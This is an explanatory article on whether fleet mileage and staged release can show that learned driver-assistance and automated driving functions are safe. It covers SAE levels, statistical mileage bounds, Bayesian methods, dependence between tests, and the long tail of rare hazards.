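# Road mileage and staged release as evidence for the safety of learned driving functions

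## How car makers test and release driver assistance

Driver assistance systems take over part of the driving, such as keeping a distance to the car ahead or steering within a lane, while a person remains the driver. Car makers and technology companies also build automated driving systems, which do all of the driving for some or all of a trip. Much of the software in both now comes from machine learning, which means engineers train it on recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To argue that these systems are safe, car makers cite the very large distances their cars have driven and their practice of releasing automation in stages, from systems that a human supervises towards systems that drive alone.

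### The SAE levels

The industry sorts driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which the engineering association SAE International publishes. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the levels by whether the driver or the system performs each task. The tasks are steering, braking and accelerating, watching the surroundings and reacting to them, and responding when the system fails or the car leaves its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a function is designed to work.

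| Level | Who watches the road | Who must respond when the system cannot go on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Car with automatic emergency braking only |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial automation | Driver | Driver | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3, conditional automation | System | Human, when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
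| 4, high automation | System | System | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5, full automation | System, without limits of domain | System | None |

Emergency braking is Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment, and the scale counts only sustained driving as automation. A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering and a Level 2 system controls both, with the driver supervising throughout. At Level 3 the human may look away but has to stay ready to take over. According to the joint ISO and SAE text in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the human to take over. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe stop without help, for example by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and parking.

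Few products reach Level 3 or higher on the SAE scale. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a dossier in the Russian daily Kommersant, puts cars from BMW, Ford and Tesla at Level 2 and Waymo at Level 4, and lists no Level 5 system as of early 2026. The availability of Level 3 systems is shrinking. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW and Mercedes-Benz had Level 3 systems on the market in April 2026, with very limited availability. S&P Global reported that BMW was discontinuing its system in the facelifted 7 Series, and expected Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from the facelifted S-Class and EQS.

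An automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip. The level describes the role that the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. For the same reason, the level does not measure safety. A Level 2 system might drive for months without an error and would remain at Level 2, because its design relies on a person to catch errors.

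### Learned driving functions

A learned driving function is a part of the driving software that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. The most common kind is a network that finds pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings in camera images. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose its structure and collect images in which people have marked the objects. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the marks as closely as possible. A deep network learns from the images which features to use, whereas programmers chose the edges, shapes and textures that older image software looked for. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review with co-authors from the truck maker Volvo, reports that an advanced network can have up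 to hundreds of millions of weights.

Cars well below Level 3 use such networks. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by an industrial working group that included Renault and Continental, named emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as functions that depend heavily on learned camera perception. In such a car, the network may detect a pedestrian ahead, and conventional code then determines when to brake. Learned networks can also plan the car's path. In the most fully learned systems, a single network turns video into steering and speed commands. It can be trained on recordings of human driving, and it need not produce an intermediate list of objects that an engineer could inspect.

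Conventional software development runs from requirement to design to verification. One engineer specifies that the car must slow when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a certain value, another turns that into code, and a third checks the code against the requirement. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, three engineers at the Japanese parts supplier DENSO, found that learned models lack both a requirements specification and a design specification. They argued that the lack of a design specification is unavoidable. Developers use learning because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, and the model's parameter values come from training.

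Using deep networks removes some of the usual checks. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls for source code reviews and coverage testing, which confirms that tests have exercised every part of the program. Borg and colleagues judged that neither technique applies to deep networks. Many networks run the same sequence of multiplications on every image, so a test with one image can exercise all of the code but give engineers almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next image.

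Engineers can write down a performance target. In an earlier paper, *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, the same DENSO engineers, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), sketched one with invented numbers. Test images would consist of 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The network would have to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a rainy night. Such a requirement can only be tested statistically, and it does not specify which pedestrians belong to the other 10%. The result also depends on the choice of images. Developers usually split one pool of data at random into training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other, but it is unknown how closely they resemble the road on which the car will later drive.

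### Conventional vehicle validation

Car makers had ways of testing vehicles long before driver assistance. They test parts on benches and prototypes on closed tracks, where they can repeat a manoeuvre exactly. They run endurance drives over rough surfaces and in heat and cold to compress years of use into months. Shortly before sale, they put a pre-release fleet on public roads, driven by employees or selected drivers, to find problems that did not appear on the track.

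This works well for brakes and simple cruise control, partly because neither has to judge what is on the road. An engineer can also state in advance that a brake must stop a car of a given weight from a given speed within a given distance. A brake's behaviour changes smoothly with conditions, so one that performs at 80 and at 120 km/h will almost certainly perform at 100. Many of its faults come from wear, heat, corrosion and vibration. Driving produces all of these, so a long endurance run provokes the failures that the maker is looking for.

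The driver makes that judgement, and the safety process relies on this. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be, and how well the driver could control it. Together, these ratings determine how strict the development has to be, on a scale from A to D. A fault that most drivers would correct with a touch of the pedal therefore requires less strict development than the same fault in a car with nobody ready to correct it.

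A learned function can cause a crash even when no component has failed. For example, a neural network that processes camera images may mistake a pedestrian for a shadow because its training did not prepare it for that image. According to Delseny and colleagues, engineers revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 found that the standard dealt with failures, and that they needed a second one for functions that fall short of their purpose without any failure. The second standard, ISO PAS 21448, is usually called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality", and explicitly covers dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified.

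Test mileage provides different evidence for a learned driving function than for hardware. Endurance driving stresses parts such as brakes, which wear out with distance. A neural network's weights do not wear out, so the network is the same after 100,000 km as on the first day, unless somebody updates it. Miles test a learned function only through the situations that happen to occur in them, so the strength of the evidence depends on sample size and selection, much as it does in an opinion poll.

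### Field testing and staged release

Field testing means driving a vehicle on public roads and counting what goes wrong. Engineers call this brute force when the volume of driving is the main evidence. Staged release, also called the evolutionary approach, means introducing automation in steps, by level of automation, speed, place or fleet size. Each step is meant to justify the next. For example, Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany with a limit of 60 km/h and later raised it to 95 km/h. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the company plans an early access programme in selected Californian cities from December 2026 for MB.Drive Assist Pro, a newer assistance system that drives from one address to another.

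Field testing is attractive partly because it exposes a car to real conditions. Testers don't have to predict what other road users might do, and where no specification exists to test against, they can test against what happens on the road instead. Kuwajima and colleagues called verification against actual data the simplest approach to guaranteeing the quality of an automated car.

Makers also have a commercial reason, apart from safety, to stay at a lower level of automation for a long time. A maker can earn money from a supervised system while it develops an unsupervised one, and its customers do the driving. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, described an industry that concentrates on "Level 2+", an informal name for Level 2 systems with abilities close to Level 3, while it builds up data, revenue and regulatory groundwork for later.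 This is a trade journalist's reading, but the economics of Level 3 support it. According to S&P Global, Level 3 equipment cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in narrow conditions, and the manufacturer is liable while the system drives. At Level 2, the driver remains responsible. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable.

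Cars on the road also supply training data. Developers improve a learned function by finding situations it handles badly and adding examples of them to the training set, and a large fleet encounters more of these situations than a few test cars can. The same miles may therefore be used both to improve the system and to argue for its safety, although the improved system differs somewhat from the one that drove them.

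### How often human drivers crash

A mileage record means little without a human baseline, which is the crash, injury or death rate of human drivers. In the United States the figures come from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The latest full set, in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), covers 3.29 trillion miles. NHTSA states the death and injury rates, and the crash rate below is its 6.18 million police-reported crashes divided by those miles.

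| United States, 2024 | Per 100 million miles | Average distance between two |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.19 | 84 million miles |
| People injured | 74 | 1.4 million miles |
| Police-reported crashes | 188 | 530,000 miles |

Newer figures for deaths are available but provisional. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, as reported in FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). That rate is best compared with the 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because rates are usually lower in winter and spring than in the rest of the year.

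The deaths in these averages are a full count, but the injury and crash totals are estimates from a sample of police reports and omit minor collisions that nobody reports. In 2024, 36,297 fatal crashes killed 39,254 people, so a company's rate of fatal crashes is not comparable with a national rate of deaths. The national average also covers very different kinds of driving. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30% of the deaths in 2024, and NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A system that drives only in places with low death rates could therefore have a lower rate than the national average without driving more safely than the people around it.

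### The argument from mileage

Kuwajima and colleagues suggested that a large number of safe automated trips, over distances as long as those human drivers cover, would effectively demonstrate that the system is as safe as human drivers. They called this impractical, since a statistically significant result could take anywhere from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions of miles. But fleets have grown a great deal since 2018. Tesla's customers have driven billions of supervised miles, and Waymo's cars have driven well over a hundred million with no human driver, so the argument is worth stating in full. It starts from a record of a fleet driving a certain distance with fewer crashes, injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, and it needs four premises.

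1. The miles are enough. The distance is so long that luck is not a plausible explanation for the low count.
2. The miles resemble future driving. The roads, weather, traffic and rare events in the record occur about as often as they will for the cars that people go on to use.
3. The software stays the same. The system that will drive tomorrow is the one that built up the record, or differs from it in no way that affects safety.
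4. The human supervisor does not explain the result. The count is low because the system drives well, and would have stayed low with nobody there to take over.

Conclusion: the system is safe, in the sense that it will cause harm no more often than human drivers do.

Makers rely on this argument again at each step of a staged release. When a maker uses the record of a supervised system to justify an unsupervised one, or the record from one city to justify opening in another, the second and fourth premises must still hold after that change.

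## How many miles a safety claim needs

The first premise of the argument from mileage is that a fleet has driven far enough to rule out luck. The number of miles this takes can be calculated statistically, and it depends mostly on which event one counts, because crashes are far more common than deaths.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every mile a fleet drives carries the same small probability p of a death, independently of every other mile. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the probability of no deaths is e^(−pn). A fleet that kills 1.09 people per 100 million miles, as American drivers did in 2013, has about a one-in-three chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. A clean record over that distance is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is better than human drivers.

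For stronger evidence, the fleet has to drive until a clean record would be improbable for any car with a rate above p. At confidence level C, that probability may be at most 1 − C:

e^(−pn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, the required distance without a death is about 3 divided by the death rate, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is 275 million miles. Conversely, after n miles without a death, the highest rate still compatible with the record is about 3/n, which is called the zero-failure bound.

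Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the figure well known in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used the binomial formula n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), which treats each mile as a separate trial. At rates this low, the two formulas agree to within two miles.

The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which would take 64 million miles, while 99% confidence takes 422 million. The choice of year for the human baseline matters less. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American fatality rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which gives distances of 272 to 214 million miles. With NHTSA's rate of 1.19 for 2024,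 the distance is 252 million.

A confidence level of 95% means that a car with a higher death rate than human drivers would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the car is as safe as human drivers. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the car was to be that safe before the driving started.

If someone dies during the test, the cars must drive farther to support the same claim. The distance must be long enough that cars with a fatality rate at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of so few deaths. With one death, the distance needed to show parity with human drivers rises from 275 million to 435 million miles, and with two it rises to 578 million.

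### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

The zero-failure bound gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate itself takes far more driving. If a fleet has x deaths in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x as a share of that estimate. For a margin of 20%, the fleet needs (1.96/0.2)² deaths, or about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin to 10% quadruples the distance to about 35 billion miles.

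Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers. They took a fleet with a true rate 20% lower, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The test succeeds if the upper end of the fleet's confidence interval lies below the human rate H. With λ for the fleet's true rate, the distance is:

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The result is about 5 billion miles. At that distance, a fleet that really is 20% better would still fail the test half the time, because chance can push its death count above the expected number. The probability of detecting a real difference is called the test's power, so this test has a power of 50%. Raising the power to 80% requires replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11.3 billion miles.

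| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human, with 80% power | 11.3 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

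The formula squares the difference H − λ, so small improvements are very hard to prove. Proving that a fleet is 5% better than human drivers takes 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into time for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 518 years to cover 11.3 billion. These durations are now outdated. Ten thousand cars at the same pace would cover 11.3 billion miles in just over five years, and Waymo has already driven enough driverless miles, in principle, for the comparison of crashes. But a fleet of ten thousand would already be in commercial service, so the proof about deaths would still come after the release it was meant to justify.

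The distances in the table are also minimums, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would increase them. Police reports are incomplete, and the death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting people.

The required distance would be shorter under a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. The car would then only have to be no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If society accepted a fatality rate up to 20% above the human rate, and the fleet's rate was actually 20% below it, the gap to detect would double and the distance would fall to a quarter, about 2.8 billion miles.

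Counting crashes instead of deaths reduces the miles needed much more. Shortly after the RAND study appeared, Bishop (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that crashes might be the better measure, because seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal and will still be in driverless cars. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would suffice, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that this holds only if the cars encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, with the same frequency.

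Bishop's shortcut also works only if the automated car's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. In the United States in 2024, about one police-reported crash in 170 was fatal. A learned system could avoid most of the minor collisions that people cause but still, once in many million miles, fail to recognise a pedestrian at high speed. Its crash record would look excellent but be a poor guide to its death rate.

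The basic calculation has not changed since 2016. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the same Poisson formula with a safety factor of 2 and arrives at 844 million failure-free miles. If the factor doubles the distance, the target is about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with learned components, still calls it impractical to demonstrate safety by mileage when the events are rare and catastrophic, and turns to methods that combine mileage with other evidence.

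### The approval trap

German engineers call the problem the approval trap. A maker must prove that an autonomous car is safe before selling it, but only a large fleet on the road could supply the proof.

The German version of the calculation also shows how hard the zero-failure test is to pass. In 2012, police in Germany recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion km of driving, or one per 210 million km. Driving three times that distance, about 630 million km, without a fatal accident would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. But a car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of doing so. A car must be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance. The test would therefore reject most cars that are moderately safer than human drivers.

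A longer test that allows some accidents is fairer to such a car. If the car is twice as safe as human drivers, a suitable distance is about 2.1 billion km, ten times the average distance between fatal accidents. Over that distance, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents, and five or fewer only about one time in twenty. The safer car would have about five on average, and at least an even chance of having no more than five. Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test kilometres, less than 2% of that distance, before it released the W212, an earlier generation of its E-Class.

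The test requires more driving on motorways, where many makers prefer to begin. German motorways had one fatal accident per 662 million km, so the same test takes 6.6 billion km. Motorways are easier for the software because they have no oncoming traffic and few pedestrians, but they are also where human drivers have the fewest fatal accidents per kilometre. The test takes less driving where people have fatal accidents more often, but a developer may not want to start there. These distances apply to one version of the car, so a significant change to the system would mean driving them again.

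### Results from ultra-reliable software

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power faced the same problem decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

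The two NASA researchers examined ways around this. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures already found and fixed, still required tens of thousands of years of testing or more. Running tests faster than real time helps only if a system rarely receives inputs. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years for a system that handles one input a day, but does not fall at all for a flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second. A driving function that processes a stream of camera images resembles the flight-control computer.

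Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider survey, which covered testing, growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They argued that combining such evidence can justify claims of higher reliability, but not high enough for the most demanding systems.

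Cars are a somewhat easier case. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours. Butler and Finelli call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. A car as safe as human drivers would fall just short of that threshold, but one only three times as safe would pass it.

Many developers aim much higher than that. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver assistance systems, set a target of one death per billion hours of driving and estimated that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles, the distance a fleet covers in a billion hours at 30 miles per hour. Under the Poisson model, driving that far without a death would give only 63% confidence that the car meets the target. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a death.

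### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main objection to the RAND study is that its method ignores everything engineers know about a car before its first test mile. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a car with that failure rate would have produced the observed record, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The outcome, called the posterior, gives the probability that the car is safe, which a classical confidence level does not.

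The difficulty is choosing the prior. A common choice is to treat all failure rates as equally likely, which gives almost the same required distance as the RAND study. Under this prior, a fleet that has driven any given distance without a death has an even chance of driving the same distance again without one. An assessor could choose a more favourable prior, but when the record contains few or no deaths, the result depends largely on the prior's exact shape, which hardly anyone could justify in detail.

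Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed a way around this, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits them.

1. The developer sets an engineering goal, ε. In the example it is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 per 10 billion miles.
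2. The assessor states a prior confidence, θ, that the car already meets this goal.
3. The assessor chooses the claim to test, p. Here it is parity with human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
4. The method finds the worst prior that fits. It places the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the lowest rate that breaks the claim. An unsafe car with a rate just above p is the hardest to tell from a safe one, because it has the best chance of a clean record.
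5. Every mile without a death shifts the odds towards the safe car. After n such miles, the odds that the claim is true are θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Setting the odds to 19 and solving for n gives:

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have only to roughly double, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With 10%, they start at 1 to 9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million. The formula also gives the distances for other starting points:

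| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Death-free miles for 95% confidence in parity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is about 50% confident in the safety claim before any driving needs the 275 million miles that RAND calculated. A more sceptical assessor needs more. An assessor who starts at 95% needs none, because that is already the required confidence.

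The 90% prior confidence reduces the miles needed, but it has to come from evidence other than driving. Establishing the goal itself by driving would take 27.5 billion miles without a death for 95% classical confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that contain no learned functions and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They concede that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the dependability now expected of autonomous vehicles.

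The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the engineering goal. Suppose the assessor has stated a prior belief only that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, but wants to show that it is 200 times safer. The worst-case prior may then place all the confidence at a rate of exactly ε, which meets the goal but not the stricter claim. This gives the stricter claim a prior probability of zero, which no number of clean miles can raise.

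Claims close to the goal are possible but require many miles. Supporting a death rate 10% above ε, with 90% prior confidence, takes about 69 billion miles, compared with 25 billion by RAND's method. The conservative method needs fewer miles than RAND's only when the claimed rate is at least a third above the goal.

After a death, the worst case changes from a car that just meets its goal to one that is nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car would almost never have produced the death, so the record counts heavily against it. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in a quadrillion miles. With that limit and 90% prior confidence, their formula raises the distance needed to show parity with human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion after a single death. With a limit of one death in a trillion miles, the distance is about 920 million. The choice of limit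 made no difference with a clean record, but after a death it changes the distance by hundreds of millions of miles, and road data can hardly check which limit is right.

### Constant rates and independent miles

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant and that miles are independent of each other. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may be false. Cars drive under changing conditions, and developers update the learned software during testing.

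If some roads are more dangerous than others and the miles are independent, the number of deaths still follows a Poisson distribution. Its rate is the average for the roads the fleet drove, so the bound holds only for that mix of roads. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, 5% of them on snow. For the snowy miles alone, the zero-failure bound is 22 deaths per 100 million miles, twenty times the human average. If the cars then move to a place where half the driving is on snow, the old record no longer supports the claim of parity.

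Discarding the old record would also waste evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to a car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor states how confident they are that summer is no more dangerous than winter, which is 90% in the example. The example uses driving scenarios rather than miles as its unit, and the claim is at most one failure per thousand scenarios, which is far easier to support than a claim about deaths.

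In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones, even though the car is the same and the new season is probably milder. Added to 200 summer scenarios, they raised the confidence from 84% to about 90%, and further winter driving would have added very little. The limit on what winter driving can add depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, the claim and the engineering goal, so a longer winter record cannot raise it. The paper leaves changes to the car itself for later work.

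Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so an unusual road layout that causes one car to fail may cause the next to fail an hour later. Repeated miles also add less evidence than the total mileage implies, because a thousand drives down the same empty street are not a thousand different tests.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments (2022)* uses a model of dependent tests that can estimate the effect, with one parameter for how often failures occur and another for how strongly each outcome depends on the one before. In the notation of *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)*, λ is the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ is higher than the overall failure rate, failures cluster, and an unsafe system is more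 likely to have long stretches without failure. For rare failures, the required distance grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ). If half of all failures were immediately followed by another, RAND's 275 million miles would become 550 million.

For a single learned component, the dependence can be much stronger. A monitor that checks the car's planned path many times a second processes almost the same scene each time. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied such a monitor, which either lets the car proceed or intervenes. They describe independence between its successive decisions as "only approximate, at best".

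Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with what the records leave out. The monitor can intervene without need or fail to intervene in real danger. In one of their illustrations, it makes 50,000 decisions and errs four times, twice in each way. A log that gives only the total of four failures doesn't show how many were missed dangers. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. A mileage record that counts crashes without describing them has the same weakness, and more miles recorded the same way do not supply the missing detail.

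## Whether past miles contain the rare events that matter

A long record supports a safety claim only if the cars go on to meet the same situations about as often as before. Engineers call a change in that mix distribution shift. It happens when the cars move to snowier roads, for example, or when a road authority starts marking its construction sites differently. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he warned that every change in the environment potentially invalidates earlier experience.

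The premise can fail even if nothing changes, because a record is a sample and may not include rare events. How much this matters depends on what is rare.

Some crashes are rare even though they arise from ordinary situations. For example, when the car ahead brakes hard on a motorway, the system might react too late only once in many million miles. A fleet encounters hard braking every day, so its miles test the system's reaction, and the zero-failure bound is a reasonable guide to the rate of such crashes.

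Other crashes are rare because they arise from rare situations, such as a sofa lying across a lane just behind a bend. A fleet may drive for years without meeting such a situation, and its record then contains no direct evidence of how its cars would react.

A learned function can also fail in a situation it meets often, for a reason nobody foresaw. The miles contain such failures, but a company that counts only crashes will overlook them as long as nobody gets hurt. Tech Brew (2026) reported that many robotaxi mishaps involve relatively common situations, such as those with school buses, rather than the unusual ones the industry calls edge cases.

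In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman instead defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, however common it is on the road. A construction worker's high-visibility vest is an edge case if the training drives avoided construction zones. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the American Powerball jackpot are one in 292 million, so a million tickets will almost certainly not include a jackpot. Someone who knew the lottery only from those tickets would have no reason to think that the jackpot exists.

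### The heavy-tail argument

Rare situations would be a minor problem if there were only a few of them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, illustrated this with a hypothetical car that has an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and asked what a billion miles of testing would achieve. He compared a case where the surprises come from 100 types of hazard with a heavy-tailed case where they come from 100,000 types, each a thousand times rarer.

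| | 100 hazard types | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average distance between surprises of any type | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Surprises in 1 billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types found in 1 billion test miles | Almost certainly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every type found | About 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

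Koopman himself concludes that, with luck, the developers of the car with 100 types fix everything. The figure of 22 billion miles comes from the Poisson model. Each type comes up about ten times in a billion miles, so its chance of going unseen over that distance is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

With the heavy tail, the developers fix about a thousand real defects, which makes the car 1% better. Almost all of the next thousand surprises will be new. To double the distance between surprises, the fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles, and the developers would have to fix every hazard it met. Both cars have the same total of surprises at the end of the test, so a developer cannot tell from the total alone which case applies.

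Koopman offered the heavy tail as a conjecture. Real driving probably has some hazards that recur often and a very large number that hardly ever do. A developer therefore makes fast progress at first, because the frequent hazards turn up early and each fix removes a lot of risk. Progress then slows as rare hazards come to account for most of the remaining risk. A developer that extrapolates its early rate of improvement will be too optimistic, and a heavier tail makes the error larger.

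### Estimating what a fleet has not met

Nobody can count the hazard types that a fleet has not met, but the types it has met exactly once are a clue to them. If the same few hazards keep coming back, the list is probably close to complete. If nearly every surprise is new, there are probably many more. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

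chance that the next mile holds an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of miles driven and N₁ is the number of types that the fleet has met exactly once. The formula follows from the Poisson model. A type that occurs at a rate of λ per mile stays unseen for n miles with probability e^(−λn), so it adds λe^(−λn) per mile to the expected rate of events of unseen types. The probability of meeting it exactly once is λn × e^(−λn), which is n times as much. Summing over all types gives the formula, which doesn't require knowing how many types there are or how rare each one is.

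Koopman's heavy-tailed distribution provides a useful check. After a billion miles, the fleet would have encountered about 990 event types exactly once. Dividing 990 by a billion gives a rate of one new type every 1.01 million miles, which matches the table.

For a more ordinary example, suppose a fleet logs 200 unsafe surprises in 100 million miles. Engineers sort them into 90 types, of which 60 occurred once, 20 occurred twice and 10 account for the remaining 100 surprises. The estimated rate of new types is 60 per 100 million miles, or one every 1.7 million miles. Since the fleet has a surprise every 500,000 miles on average, about 30% of its next surprises will be of a new type. Perfect fixes for all 90 known types would remove the other 70%.

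The estimate's standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n, where N₂ is the number of types encountered twice. In this example the standard error is 10 per 100 million miles, so the 95% range is about 40 to 80 surprises of new types per 100 million miles.

Like the zero-failure bound, the estimate assumes independent events and a constant rate, so the old log is a poor guide to future hazards when the cars move to a new climate or run new software. It also assumes that someone notices every surprise, including those that don't end in a crash, which is hard to guarantee in an empty car.

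The sorting is also a matter of judgement. One engineer may put every stopped school bus in a single type, while another separates buses at dusk from buses in rain. Finer sorting produces more types that occurred only once, which raises the estimate. Finally, the formula gives a scraped kerb the same weight as a pedestrian's death. An assessor concerned with deaths would have to apply it only to severe hazards, which are far fewer.

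### Why learned functions make this harder

Engineers can rely on a brake, but not a learned function, to behave smoothly between test points. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry and rainy roads that then encounters a damp one. The system might treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet. It would have no basis for responding to a frozen or flooded road.

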